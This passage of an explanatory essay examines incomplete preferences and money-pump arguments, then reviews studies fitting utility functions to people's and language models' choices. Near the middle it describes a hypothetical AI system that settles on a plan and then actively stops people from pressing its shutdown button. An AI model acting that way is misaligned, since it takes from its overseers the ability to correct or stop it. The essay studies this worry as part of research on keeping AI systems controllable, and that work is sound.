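At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might take either option. If she declines offer 3, she risks ending up with the poorer race and can't get anything she prefers to the race on offer, so, being cautious, she would accept. At offer 2 she would then be choosing between a very poor walk and the race, and again she might take either. If she declined offer 1, she would therefore risk getting the walk that scores 2, with no chance of anything she prefers to the walk that scores 3. So she accepts offer 1 and loses a sponsor, although she could have kept the original walk by declining every offer.

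This series does force her, but only if she takes precautions and treats each choice as if the earlier ones had never happened.

### Refusing to do worse than an option already declined

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything it likes less than one of them. Mara turns down a walk with a hospice score of 4 when she swaps it for the race. So when the organiser offers her a walk with a score of 3, she says no and runs the race.

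He also proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can either take *X* now or go on to choose between *Y* and *Z*.

1. It goes on only if it doesn't prefer *X* to both *Y* and *Z*. Otherwise it would take *X*.
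2. Suppose the policy then made it act against a preference. It would have to forbid one option, say *Y*, because the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, and leave it with *Z* even though it prefers *Y* to *Z*.
3. By transitivity, it would then prefer *X* to *Z* as well.
4. So it would prefer *X* to both *Y* and *Z*, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning works for longer series. Mara's policy settles only choices that her preferences left open. This gives it a clear advantage over the candidate's resolution to decline every contract, which would have made him pass up something he preferred.

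It also protects her from Gustafsson's four offers. If she reached offer 4, she would have turned down the race with a score of 8, so she would refuse the one with a score of 7 and keep the original walk. She wouldn't accept offer 2 either, since she would have turned down a better walk at offer 1. Declining offer 1 would therefore lead to the race or the original walk. She prefers the original walk to the one in offer 1 and doesn't like the race any less than that one, so she has no reason to accept a worse walk for safety.

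### Whether past choices should matter

Thornley's policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, and Gustafsson thinks this is its flaw. His objection to proposals like Thornley's is that when Mara has to choose between the race and the poorer walk, she has no reason to rule out the poorer walk. She could have had a better walk earlier, but that is now a sunk cost, and he says he isn't worried that agents will have bad memories.

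The objection is stronger if we compare Mara with a neighbour who has the same preferences. Nobody offered him the original walk, and he now has to choose between the race and the poorer walk. He may choose either. It seems strange that Mara is not allowed the same choice, when she would get the same Saturday.

But people who worry about sunk costs usually go wrong by giving up something they now prefer. The theatregoer has a worse evening because she can't bear to waste the ticket. Mara gives up nothing she prefers by running the race, so the comparison doesn't show that she is making a mistake. Tenenbaum's self-torturer is more like her. The self-torturer could refuse a slight increase in pain for money because of the series the exchange belonged to, even though the woman with back pain could accept the same exchange. Bratman likewise thinks a person's earlier decisions can settle what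 her desires leave open. Gustafsson recognises that his argument would fail if a rule like this could bind someone at the second choice, so he gives a separate defence of Separability.

Even if he is right about rationality, that isn't enough to support the AI researchers' prediction. An engineer could build a system that avoids these losses by remembering what it has turned down, whether or not a philosopher could find a reason for its second choice. The prediction would come true only if advanced systems lacked this kind of policy, and nothing in the money pump suggests that they would lack it.

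### Whether the gaps would show

Someone might accept all this and reply that Mara only seems to have kept her gap. An observer sees her reliably choose the race over the poorer walk, as she would if she preferred the race. After enough choices, her memory of them might have the same effect as a complete ranking.

Thornley answers with a pattern of choices that no complete ranking explains. Mara swaps the walk for the race and then swaps back. The organiser then offers her a race with an extra sponsor, (9, 0, 9), and she declines. If her preferences were complete, the first two swaps would mean she was indifferent between the walk and the race, so she would take the improved race. But Thornley's policy allows her to decline, because she prefers none of the options she has turned down to the walk.

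The policy gives Mara a preference for the race in that situation if reliably choosing it is enough to count as preferring it. If she must also be willing to give something up for a better chance of the race, she has no such preference, because she wouldn't give up a penny of her sponsorship to make it more likely. Thornley admits that some gaps may close as an agent faces more choices. That is much weaker than the coherence argument's conclusion, because the agent would have no reason to rank everything in advance and might never face the choices that would make it do so.

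### A committee that misses a better walk

Before Thornley proposed his policy, Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* suggested another way for an agent with gaps to avoid money pumps, the committee with vetoes. When Mara has signed up for the original walk, the committee member that gives her father half the weight vetoes the race, so the organiser never gets to offer her the poorer walk.

But suppose a sponsor is about to join rather than drop out, so that after the race the organiser would offer Mara a better walk, scoring (5, 6, 5). The committee still vetoes the first swap. Mara stays with a hospice score of 4, when two swaps would have raised it to 5 without lowering her other scores. Her totals would have risen from 5 to 5.33 and from 5.25 to 5.5, so both members would have been better off without the veto.

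The veto therefore keeps an agent from taking sure losses, but the agent can still miss certain gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character J maintains that real systems often avoid money pumps but much more rarely take every certain gain. N replies that competent market participants would do both. Both could be right, since J is describing systems in general and N is describing competent ones. The AI systems that worried coherence theorists would presumably be competent, so N's claim would apply to them.

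Thornley's remedy is to compare whole sequences of trades. An agent should reject a sequence if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function in its set and better on at least one. It can choose freely among the rest. Mara would reject keeping the original walk, because the better walk scores higher on both sets of weights. So she makes the first swap, and can then either run the race or go on the better walk. Under the same rule, she can't make both swaps when the second walk is worse than the original, so the rule includes the policy of never doing worse than an option already declined.

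### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind about agents with gaps in their preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such agents would do better, even by their existing preferences, if they filled those gaps. In their example, the two have to share a pizza, and each can veto any trade. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They will therefore never trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

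John and David can solve this with a contract. John promises not to veto the trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. If the two trades are equally common, John and David eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often, and pepperoni more often.

Mara's committee could do the same. Suppose that on half of her Saturdays she has signed up for the original walk and someone offers her the race, and on the other half she has signed up for the race and someone offers her the better walk. Whether she refuses every swap or accepts every swap, she spends half her Saturdays on the race. She spends the other half on the original walk if she refuses and on the better walk if she accepts.

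Now suppose the second kind of Saturday is twice as common as the first. Accepting every swap would cut the race from two Saturdays in three to one in three, and the member with equal weights might object. So she tosses a coin whenever someone offers her the better walk, and accepts only on heads. She still races on two Saturdays in three, and on the remaining third she takes the better walk instead of the original one. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a random rule exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no such options exist, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences.

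Thornley replies that the gain comes from planning, and that Mara could have it without completing her preferences. If she treats the two kinds of Saturday as one series, accepting every swap beats refusing every swap, with averages of 5.5 against 5.33 for equal weights and about 4.88 against 4.75 when her father counts for half. Thornley's rule already excludes refusing every swap. She would still have no preference between the walk and the race on a Saturday that stood alone.

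He adds that it is hard to see when an agent would feel any pressure to change. If Mara knows which trades are coming, she can use his rule. If she doesn't, she may miss the better walk, but she won't know she missed it, so she will have no reason to revise her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their subagents to be shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. This would make sense if a designer, evolution or training had set the agent's preferences beforehand. But then they have shown how a farsighted designer could improve a shortsighted agent, not that an agent with gaps in its preferences would see a need to fill them.

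Even the designer has to know something about the trades Mara will be offered. Suppose that half the time choosing the race would lead to an offer of a better walk, and half the time choosing the walk would lead to an offer of a better race. If a shortsighted Mara chooses the walk with probability *p*, she misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 50% whatever *p* is. Committing her to one of the two outings helps only if one kind of case is more common.

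### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth objects that Thornley's rule suits only small, simple problems. Real agents seldom know in advance which trades they will be able to make, and he suspects that the rule works in the examples only because they are simple.

Suppose Mara thinks that if she swaps the original walk for the race, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer her the better walk, which she would accept. Swapping therefore gives her an even chance of ending up with the race or the better walk. Swapping is better with equal weights, averaging 5.5 against 5 for keeping the original walk, but worse when her father counts for half, averaging about 4.88 against 5.25. Thornley concludes that she has another gap, and can reasonably swap or not.

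A critic objects that Mara should prefer to swap. If she swaps, she will get either a better walk or the race, which she doesn't like any less than the walk. The critic's principle is that she should prefer a gamble to an alternative if, by her own preferences, the gamble never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better.

Thornley shows that this principle would give her cyclic preferences. Four arrangements that depend on a coin toss illustrate this, with hospice scores of 7 for the poorer race and 9 for the better one.

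| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race |
| 2 | Poorer race | Better walk |
| 3 | Walk | Walk |
| 4 | Poorer walk | Better race |

Arrangement 1 beats 2 on heads, and on tails Mara has a gap between the race and the better walk, so under the principle she should prefer 1. Likewise, 2 beats 3 on tails, 3 beats 4 on heads, and 4 beats 1 on tails, and each time she has a gap between the outings she would get if the coin landed the other way. If she tried to take every possible improvement, she would be in the same position as the candidate with three contracts. This is a strong reason to reject the principle and to judge her choice by her prospects when she makes it.

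Agents with gaps in their preferences still face some limits when they choose under risk. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for each outcome of the second, the first gives her an equal chance of an outcome she prefers. This supports Hare's view that Mara should choose the coin toss with extra sponsors. She can follow this rule without ranking the walk against the race. The rule also doesn't require her to swap here, because she might end up with the race, which she doesn't prefer to the walk.

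### Petersen's result

Thornley's proof covers an agent that knows which trades are coming. Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent looks at the plans it could still carry out, sets aside any it likes less than another, and never adopts one that was already worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens and however large the problem is. Its preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle among them includes a strict preference. The rule breaks ties and never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

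Petersen then asks whether the rule would gradually give the agent complete preferences, a process he calls trammelling. He describes a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay, since the water was equally acceptable when it started.

Options that the agent had never considered are harder to deal with, because it can't have planned for them. Petersen proves that some trammelling can happen in this case, but only up to a limit. Suppose we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two from different classes. Its choice will then always stay open between at least one option from each class.

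This would suit someone who could compare all walks with each other and all races with each other, but never a walk with a race. Mara can't compare the race with the original walk, but she would prefer a walk with a hospice score of 7 to the race, so her possible outings can't all be sorted into such classes. The more useful part of Petersen's result for her is that she can still choose among any options she can't compare, provided she has never come across anything she prefers to one of them.

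Wentworth was not persuaded by Petersen's post. In a comment, he argues that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. This matters to him because Thornley wants to use gaps to keep AI systems under control. A system with no preference between shutting down sooner and later might not spend resources on preventing or causing its own shutdown. Wentworth worries that it would first choose between a plan in which people press the shutdown button and one in which they don't, and then actively stop them from changing the outcome.

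The mule example suggests that this isn't inevitable. If someone moves the hay out of reach, the mule can drink the water instead, and it has no reason to fight for the hay. But Wentworth is right that anyone who wants a safe machine has to care about what it does after it has chosen, and proving that it never suffers a sure loss doesn't establish what it will do then.

An agent that prefers one thing to another will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose what it now likes less. Thornley acknowledges that an agent with a gap has no similar reason to protect it. If Mara came to prefer the race to the walk, she would choose the race, which is no worse by her present preferences. So even if sure losses don't push an AI system to complete its preferences, it may not resist if something else does. Thornley has considered training such a system to want to keep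 its present pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

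## Tests of whether people and language models have one objective

An agent may have a single objective even if it doesn't need one to avoid sure losses. Psychologists and economists have long looked for such an objective in people's choices, and AI researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

A test may show that an agent's answers are consistent, so that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A; that a utility function fitted to some of its choices predicts others; or that a single objective guides what it does. These findings are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge at a wine competition ranks fifty wines. Her ranking may contain no cycles, and numbers fitted to half of her comparisons may predict the rest, but the ranking may not guide what she drinks at home, where she may choose beer. We can also predict most of her choices without perfect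 consistency, if she contradicts herself only about wines that are nearly equal.

### Cycles in choosing a partner

May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that in many economic situations no utility function even approximately reflects people's preferences. In his best-known experiment, 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

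| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is more intelligent and richer than Y, Y is more intelligent and better-looking than Z, and Z is better-looking and richer than X. A student who always picks the partner who is better in two of the three respects will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a circle like the one Mara got when she put her swim, hike and cake sale to a vote. Seventeen of the students chose in a circle, and the other 45 had a consistent order.

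Three choices between pairs have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. If the students had chosen by tossing coins, we would expect about 15 cycles, so 17 is unremarkable. But coin tosses would have produced cycles in both directions, and all 17 ran in the same direction, from X to Y to Z and back to X.

This still doesn't prove that those students had cyclic preferences. Overall, the students chose X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. If each student had decided each pair independently and at random, with these odds, about 19 of them would have formed this cycle and only one the opposite cycle. Someone who finds X and Z hard to compare might choose Z on a whim and complete a cycle by accident. May would have had to ask the same students repeatedly to distinguish accidental cycles from those that really did come from counting criteria.

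The 45 consistent students are weak evidence for a utility function, since about as many would have been consistent if they had all chosen by flipping coins. Three options are also too few to test whether a function predicts anything new. The experiment does show how easily someone could end up in a cycle by combining several criteria in a simple way. Most people want their choices to be transitive and are uneasy when they learn that they aren't, so some of the 17 might have changed an answer if May had pointed out the cycle. On Worsnip's test, that tendency to revise would make their original choices incoherent.

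### When one means serves several goals

Aquinas thought people prefer a thing that serves more purposes. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski found in 2007 that such a thing can also seem less effective for each purpose. They told some people that eating tomatoes helps to prevent cancer, and others that it helps to prevent both cancer and a degenerative eye disease. According to the marketing company HubSpot, people who heard only about cancer rated tomatoes 12% more effective against it. People also think exercise is more useful for losing weight when they aren't told that it slows ageing.

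These experiments are based on a theory that people's goals form a network, with links to the means of achieving them. The more goals a means is linked to, the weaker each link seems. *Counterfinality* uses the same theory to predict the opposite effect, that a means seems better for one goal because it harms another. For example, chocolate may seem more delicious to someone on a diet.

These findings concern people's beliefs about means, such as eating tomatoes, and a person with a single objective can have false beliefs about means. The findings matter more to anyone trying to measure that objective. Mara's walk serves three aims and lunch serves one, so if she filled in her table by intuition, she might underrate the walk on every line. A weighted sum of her scores would then include the mistake, however carefully she chose the weights.

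A means that serves several goals can seem less effective for each one and still be more attractive overall. *Temptations as Multifinal Means* reports two studies of people with very restrictive goals. If a diet forbids cake, eating cake satisfies both a wish for something sweet and a wish to be free of the rules. The studies supported the prediction that people would value such a temptation more than something that served only one goal, but think it less effective. So Aquinas's claim about what people prefer is compatible with the experiments on tomatoes.

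Köpetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, raises a bigger problem for a single objective. A person thinking about several goals can avoid conflict by considering only means that serve them all. Her preferences among means should then change with the other goals she is thinking about. If Mara is thinking only of exercise and the hospice, she will choose the race, which is best for both, but if someone mentions her father, she will look for something that serves all three aims and find the walk.

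If a reminder changes how much Mara's father counts, no fixed set of weights describes her choices. A theorist could treat "the walk, while thinking of her father" as a separate outcome, but a utility function that allows this for every choice can fit any behavior. A better test would be which option Mara stands by once she has all three aims in mind. If she always settles on the walk, she may have a stable objective but sometimes overlook part of it.

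### Conflict and taking turns

In 1988, Robert Emmons and Laura King asked undergraduates to list their personal strivings, or what they were typically trying to do, and to judge whether success in one would help or harm another. Students whose strivings conflicted more reported more unhappiness and physical complaints. Emmons and King also sampled what students were doing and thinking during the day, and found that students acted less on conflicting strivings but spent more time thinking about them.

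We can't tell from this whether conflict makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may also notice more conflict. Conflict itself also isn't evidence against a single objective. Someone with exact weights for her career and her children still has to leave work early or miss the school play. The brooding is more relevant, because a person whose objective already determined what to do would have less to brood about. But someone who broods could also be wondering how to do both, or regretting what she has to give up.

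Some research on goal conflict has failed to replicate. Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of published research, describes an experiment in which some people wrote about a conflict between their goals before browsing books. In the original study, writing about conflict made people browse for longer when the experimenters presented browsing as work. The replication, with about five times as many observations, found no evidence of this. It tested a different effect from the ones Emmons and King reported, but its result is a good reason to be cautious about small experiments in this area.

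People often deal with competing goals by alternating between them. In one of four studies in *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (Fishbach and Dhar, 2005), dieters marked on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. For some, the scale had a wide range, which made the distance look small. Of these dieters, 85% then chose a chocolate bar over an apple, compared with 58% of the others. People who thought they had made progress on one goal felt freer to pursue another.

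Tenenbaum could say that these dieters had done enough for their diet that day. A decision theorist could say that losing another pound is worth less to someone who thinks she has already lost several. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same choice. But it is evidence against the idea that people always choose in favor of the goal they care about more, since the scale didn't change how much anyone cared about being thin.

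In *Departures from optimality when pursuing multiple approach or avoidance goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) gave people two goals and had them choose repeatedly which one to work on. Because the researchers had set the goals, they could compare each choice with the best one, which they calculated by working backwards from the end. When people were trying to reach two targets, they favoured the goal that was going better more often than they should have, and when they were trying to avoid two bad results, they favoured the goal that was going worse. A replication in 2019 found the same pattern.

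This is the clearest evidence here that people can depart from an objective systematically, because random errors would not lean one way for targets and the other way for threats. The participants may still have been maximising something, such as a utility that reflects their attitudes to risk, but not the quantity the experimenters calculated. But if "reaching" and "avoiding" were just two descriptions of the same results, no utility function over those results would explain both patterns.

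Bratman's remedy is planning, and deciding exactly when and where to act does help people achieve a single goal. But the benefit usually disappears when they make such plans for several goals at once, apparently because they see how hard it will be to do everything. They do better if someone presents the whole set as manageable. So a plan can be consistent and still weaken a person's commitment to its aims.

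### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

A language model is easier to test than a student because a researcher can ask it thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

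For most experiments, they asked a model each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and averaged the results. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they didn't ask about them all. A program kept choosing new pairs in which the outcomes seemed close in value or had rarely come up.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility as varying around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*), the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

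*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is ½. The formula then predicts that the model picks *x* 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it predicts 50%.

The formula allows for occasional slips but, like any utility function, can't represent a firm cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. So if the fitted utilities predict a model's answers well, its preferences must roughly fit a single ranking.

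Mazeika and colleagues report three trends as models become larger or more capable:

- *Decisiveness*: the models more often choose the same outcome however the question presents it.
- *Cycles*: the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle falls below 1% for the largest models, whereas coin tosses would give 25%.
- *Fit*: the fitted utilities become more accurate at predicting comparisons that weren't used to fit them.

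Mazeika and colleagues take decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. This is doubtful because the prompt doesn't let the model answer that it can't compare the options. When models were not decisive, they often chose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging the two orders turns such answers into 50% for each outcome, which improved the fit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always choosing one letter indicates indifference.

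But a model with a preferential gap could answer the same way. To tell the difference, we would have to repeat the question with a small improvement to one outcome, as with the Fabergé egg and the dollar.

The low rate of cycles is also less impressive than it sounds, because three outcomes from such a varied list will usually differ greatly in value. Hardly anyone would have cyclic preferences among a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid. The result shows that large models broadly rank outcomes from better to worse, but it provides little evidence about how consistently they rank outcomes of similar value.

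The accuracy of the predictions is the best evidence, since a fitted function couldn't predict random answers. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same when the questions came in seven languages, contained typing errors, or followed pages of unrelated computer code. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected utility theorem requires. Simple statistical models could also estimate an outcome's utility from the language model's internal activity while it read the description. The model therefore contains this information, though it may not use it to choose.

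### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of options shows much. They ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If Mara prefers the walk to the race, she should still prefer the walk when it gains an extra sponsor. If she then switched to the race, her preferences would form a cycle, because she prefers the walk with the extra sponsor over the original walk, which she prefers to the race.

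The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made seven-rung ladders with the original in the middle. The rungs differ in quality or severity but never in number, so a ladder could go from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. People revised some of the ladders, then GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs of each were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

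Each model then chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and outside statement, the win rates of the seven rungs form a curve. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. If a model chooses the fourth rung 50% of the time and the fifth rung 48% of the time, the curve fails.

Across 16 model versions, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time. The models could therefore identify the better rung, but they sometimes chose it less often than the worse one when each was compared with the same alternative.

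The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for models tested both with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out its thinking before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

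Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. That is true of the GPT-5.4 models, where Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

Their case against the claim that coherence grows with size is stronger. Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60% of its curves without reasoning. They suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, but they didn't test this. They could compare several sizes only within the GPT-5.4 family.

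### How much the failures matter

A curve has six steps, and a model fails if the curve falls at any of them. A model with a one-in-twelve chance of error at each step, independent of the others, would pass (11/12)⁶ of its curves, or about 59%, which is about the average score. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because the earlier one mostly compared outcomes that were far apart, while the ladders compare outcomes that are close together, where errors are more likely.

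The test can also be too lenient. If every rung of a ladder beats an asteroid strike, the win rate is 100% throughout and the curve passes without testing anything. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its individual curves showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest share for any model. Some of its apparent coherence may come from outside statements that were much better or much worse than the whole ladder.

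At the other extreme, only 10.1% of the curves passed for a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained to act as an assistant, although 87.4% of its curves rose reliably. Ajayi and colleagues scored this version from the probabilities it gave to each answer. These would rarely be exactly equal for two rungs, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

They also tested whether the language model's choices could be predicted from only the height of the rung and the identity of the outside statement. They fitted a simple statistical model to the choices in 80% of the pairings between a rung and an outside statement, then tested it on the other 20%. Given one trial in which the language model had chosen the rung and one in which it hadn't, the statistical model gave the rung a higher probability of being chosen in the first trial 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the rungs, this fell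 to 66.4%.

This test shows that models respond to improvements in a way that carries over to new pairings. It predicts choices along one ladder at a time and doesn't place every outcome on a common scale, so it doesn't test for a full utility function. Ajayi and colleagues say the models behave as if they had some hidden utility over the rungs. They reject the claim that the models are fully consistent, but their results support calling them fairly predictable.

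It is less clear whether the failures are random or systematic. Without reasoning, the models passed an average of 68% of the curves about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would affect every subject equally, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. Noise also wouldn't affect every subject equally, because it reverses more choices when the options are close.

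The failures weren't random either. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, and the models usually chose one side firmly. A model might firmly prefer the fourth rung to an outside statement and then, just as firmly, prefer that statement to the fifth. The model may be reacting to some detail of the wording, which could be tested by rewriting the fifth rung without changing its meaning. If the reversal disappeared, the wording caused it. If it persisted through many rewrites, the model would have a real cycle in its preferences. The earlier study's tests with rewritten questions can't show which explanation is right, because two sets of utilities for hundreds of outcomes can agree closely overall and still put neighbouring outcomes in a different order.

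### From answers to actions

All these choices are between descriptions and have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing action by asking questions without fixed options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, though the models still only said what they would do. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities don't explain a large minority of the choices.

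The researchers also tested whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. In each of 20 short scenarios, a starting situation led to a good or bad result with some probability, as when hard work makes a promotion more likely. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to their likely results. When the researchers reversed the odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern largely disappeared. This suggests that the models use information about causes when they rank outcomes, but it doesn't show whether they would take the means to an end they had ranked highly.

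A model's fitted utilities can also conflict with its stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers about different numbers of lives that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's. If the model had one objective, the utilities, the answer, or both would misrepresent it. We could find out which only by observing what the model does when it has to choose whom to help.

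The most direct test of whether an objective guides action is to change the objective and see whether the actions change with it. Mazeika and colleagues did something like this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, made up of imaginary Americans whose votes another model supplied. On comparisons it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But on questions without fixed options, the rate at which it named the outcome with the highest utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

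They read this as evidence that the model mostly kept using its utilities even after those utilities had changed. The method is good, but this model is a poor subject for it because it named its favourite outcome only about a third of the time to begin with. A larger model would be a better subject, especially on tasks with many steps.

Such a test would have to account for language models' tendency to work towards whatever a user has asked for. Suppose a model consistently says that it would rather reduce poverty than win a chess game, and a user then asks it to win one. It will probably try to win. That might be because it cares most about helping the user, or because its answers about poverty have nothing to do with how it chooses moves. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could let the model earn something for each cause during the game by weakening its position, and see whether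 the rates at which it earlier said it would trade one goal for another predict which pieces it gives up.
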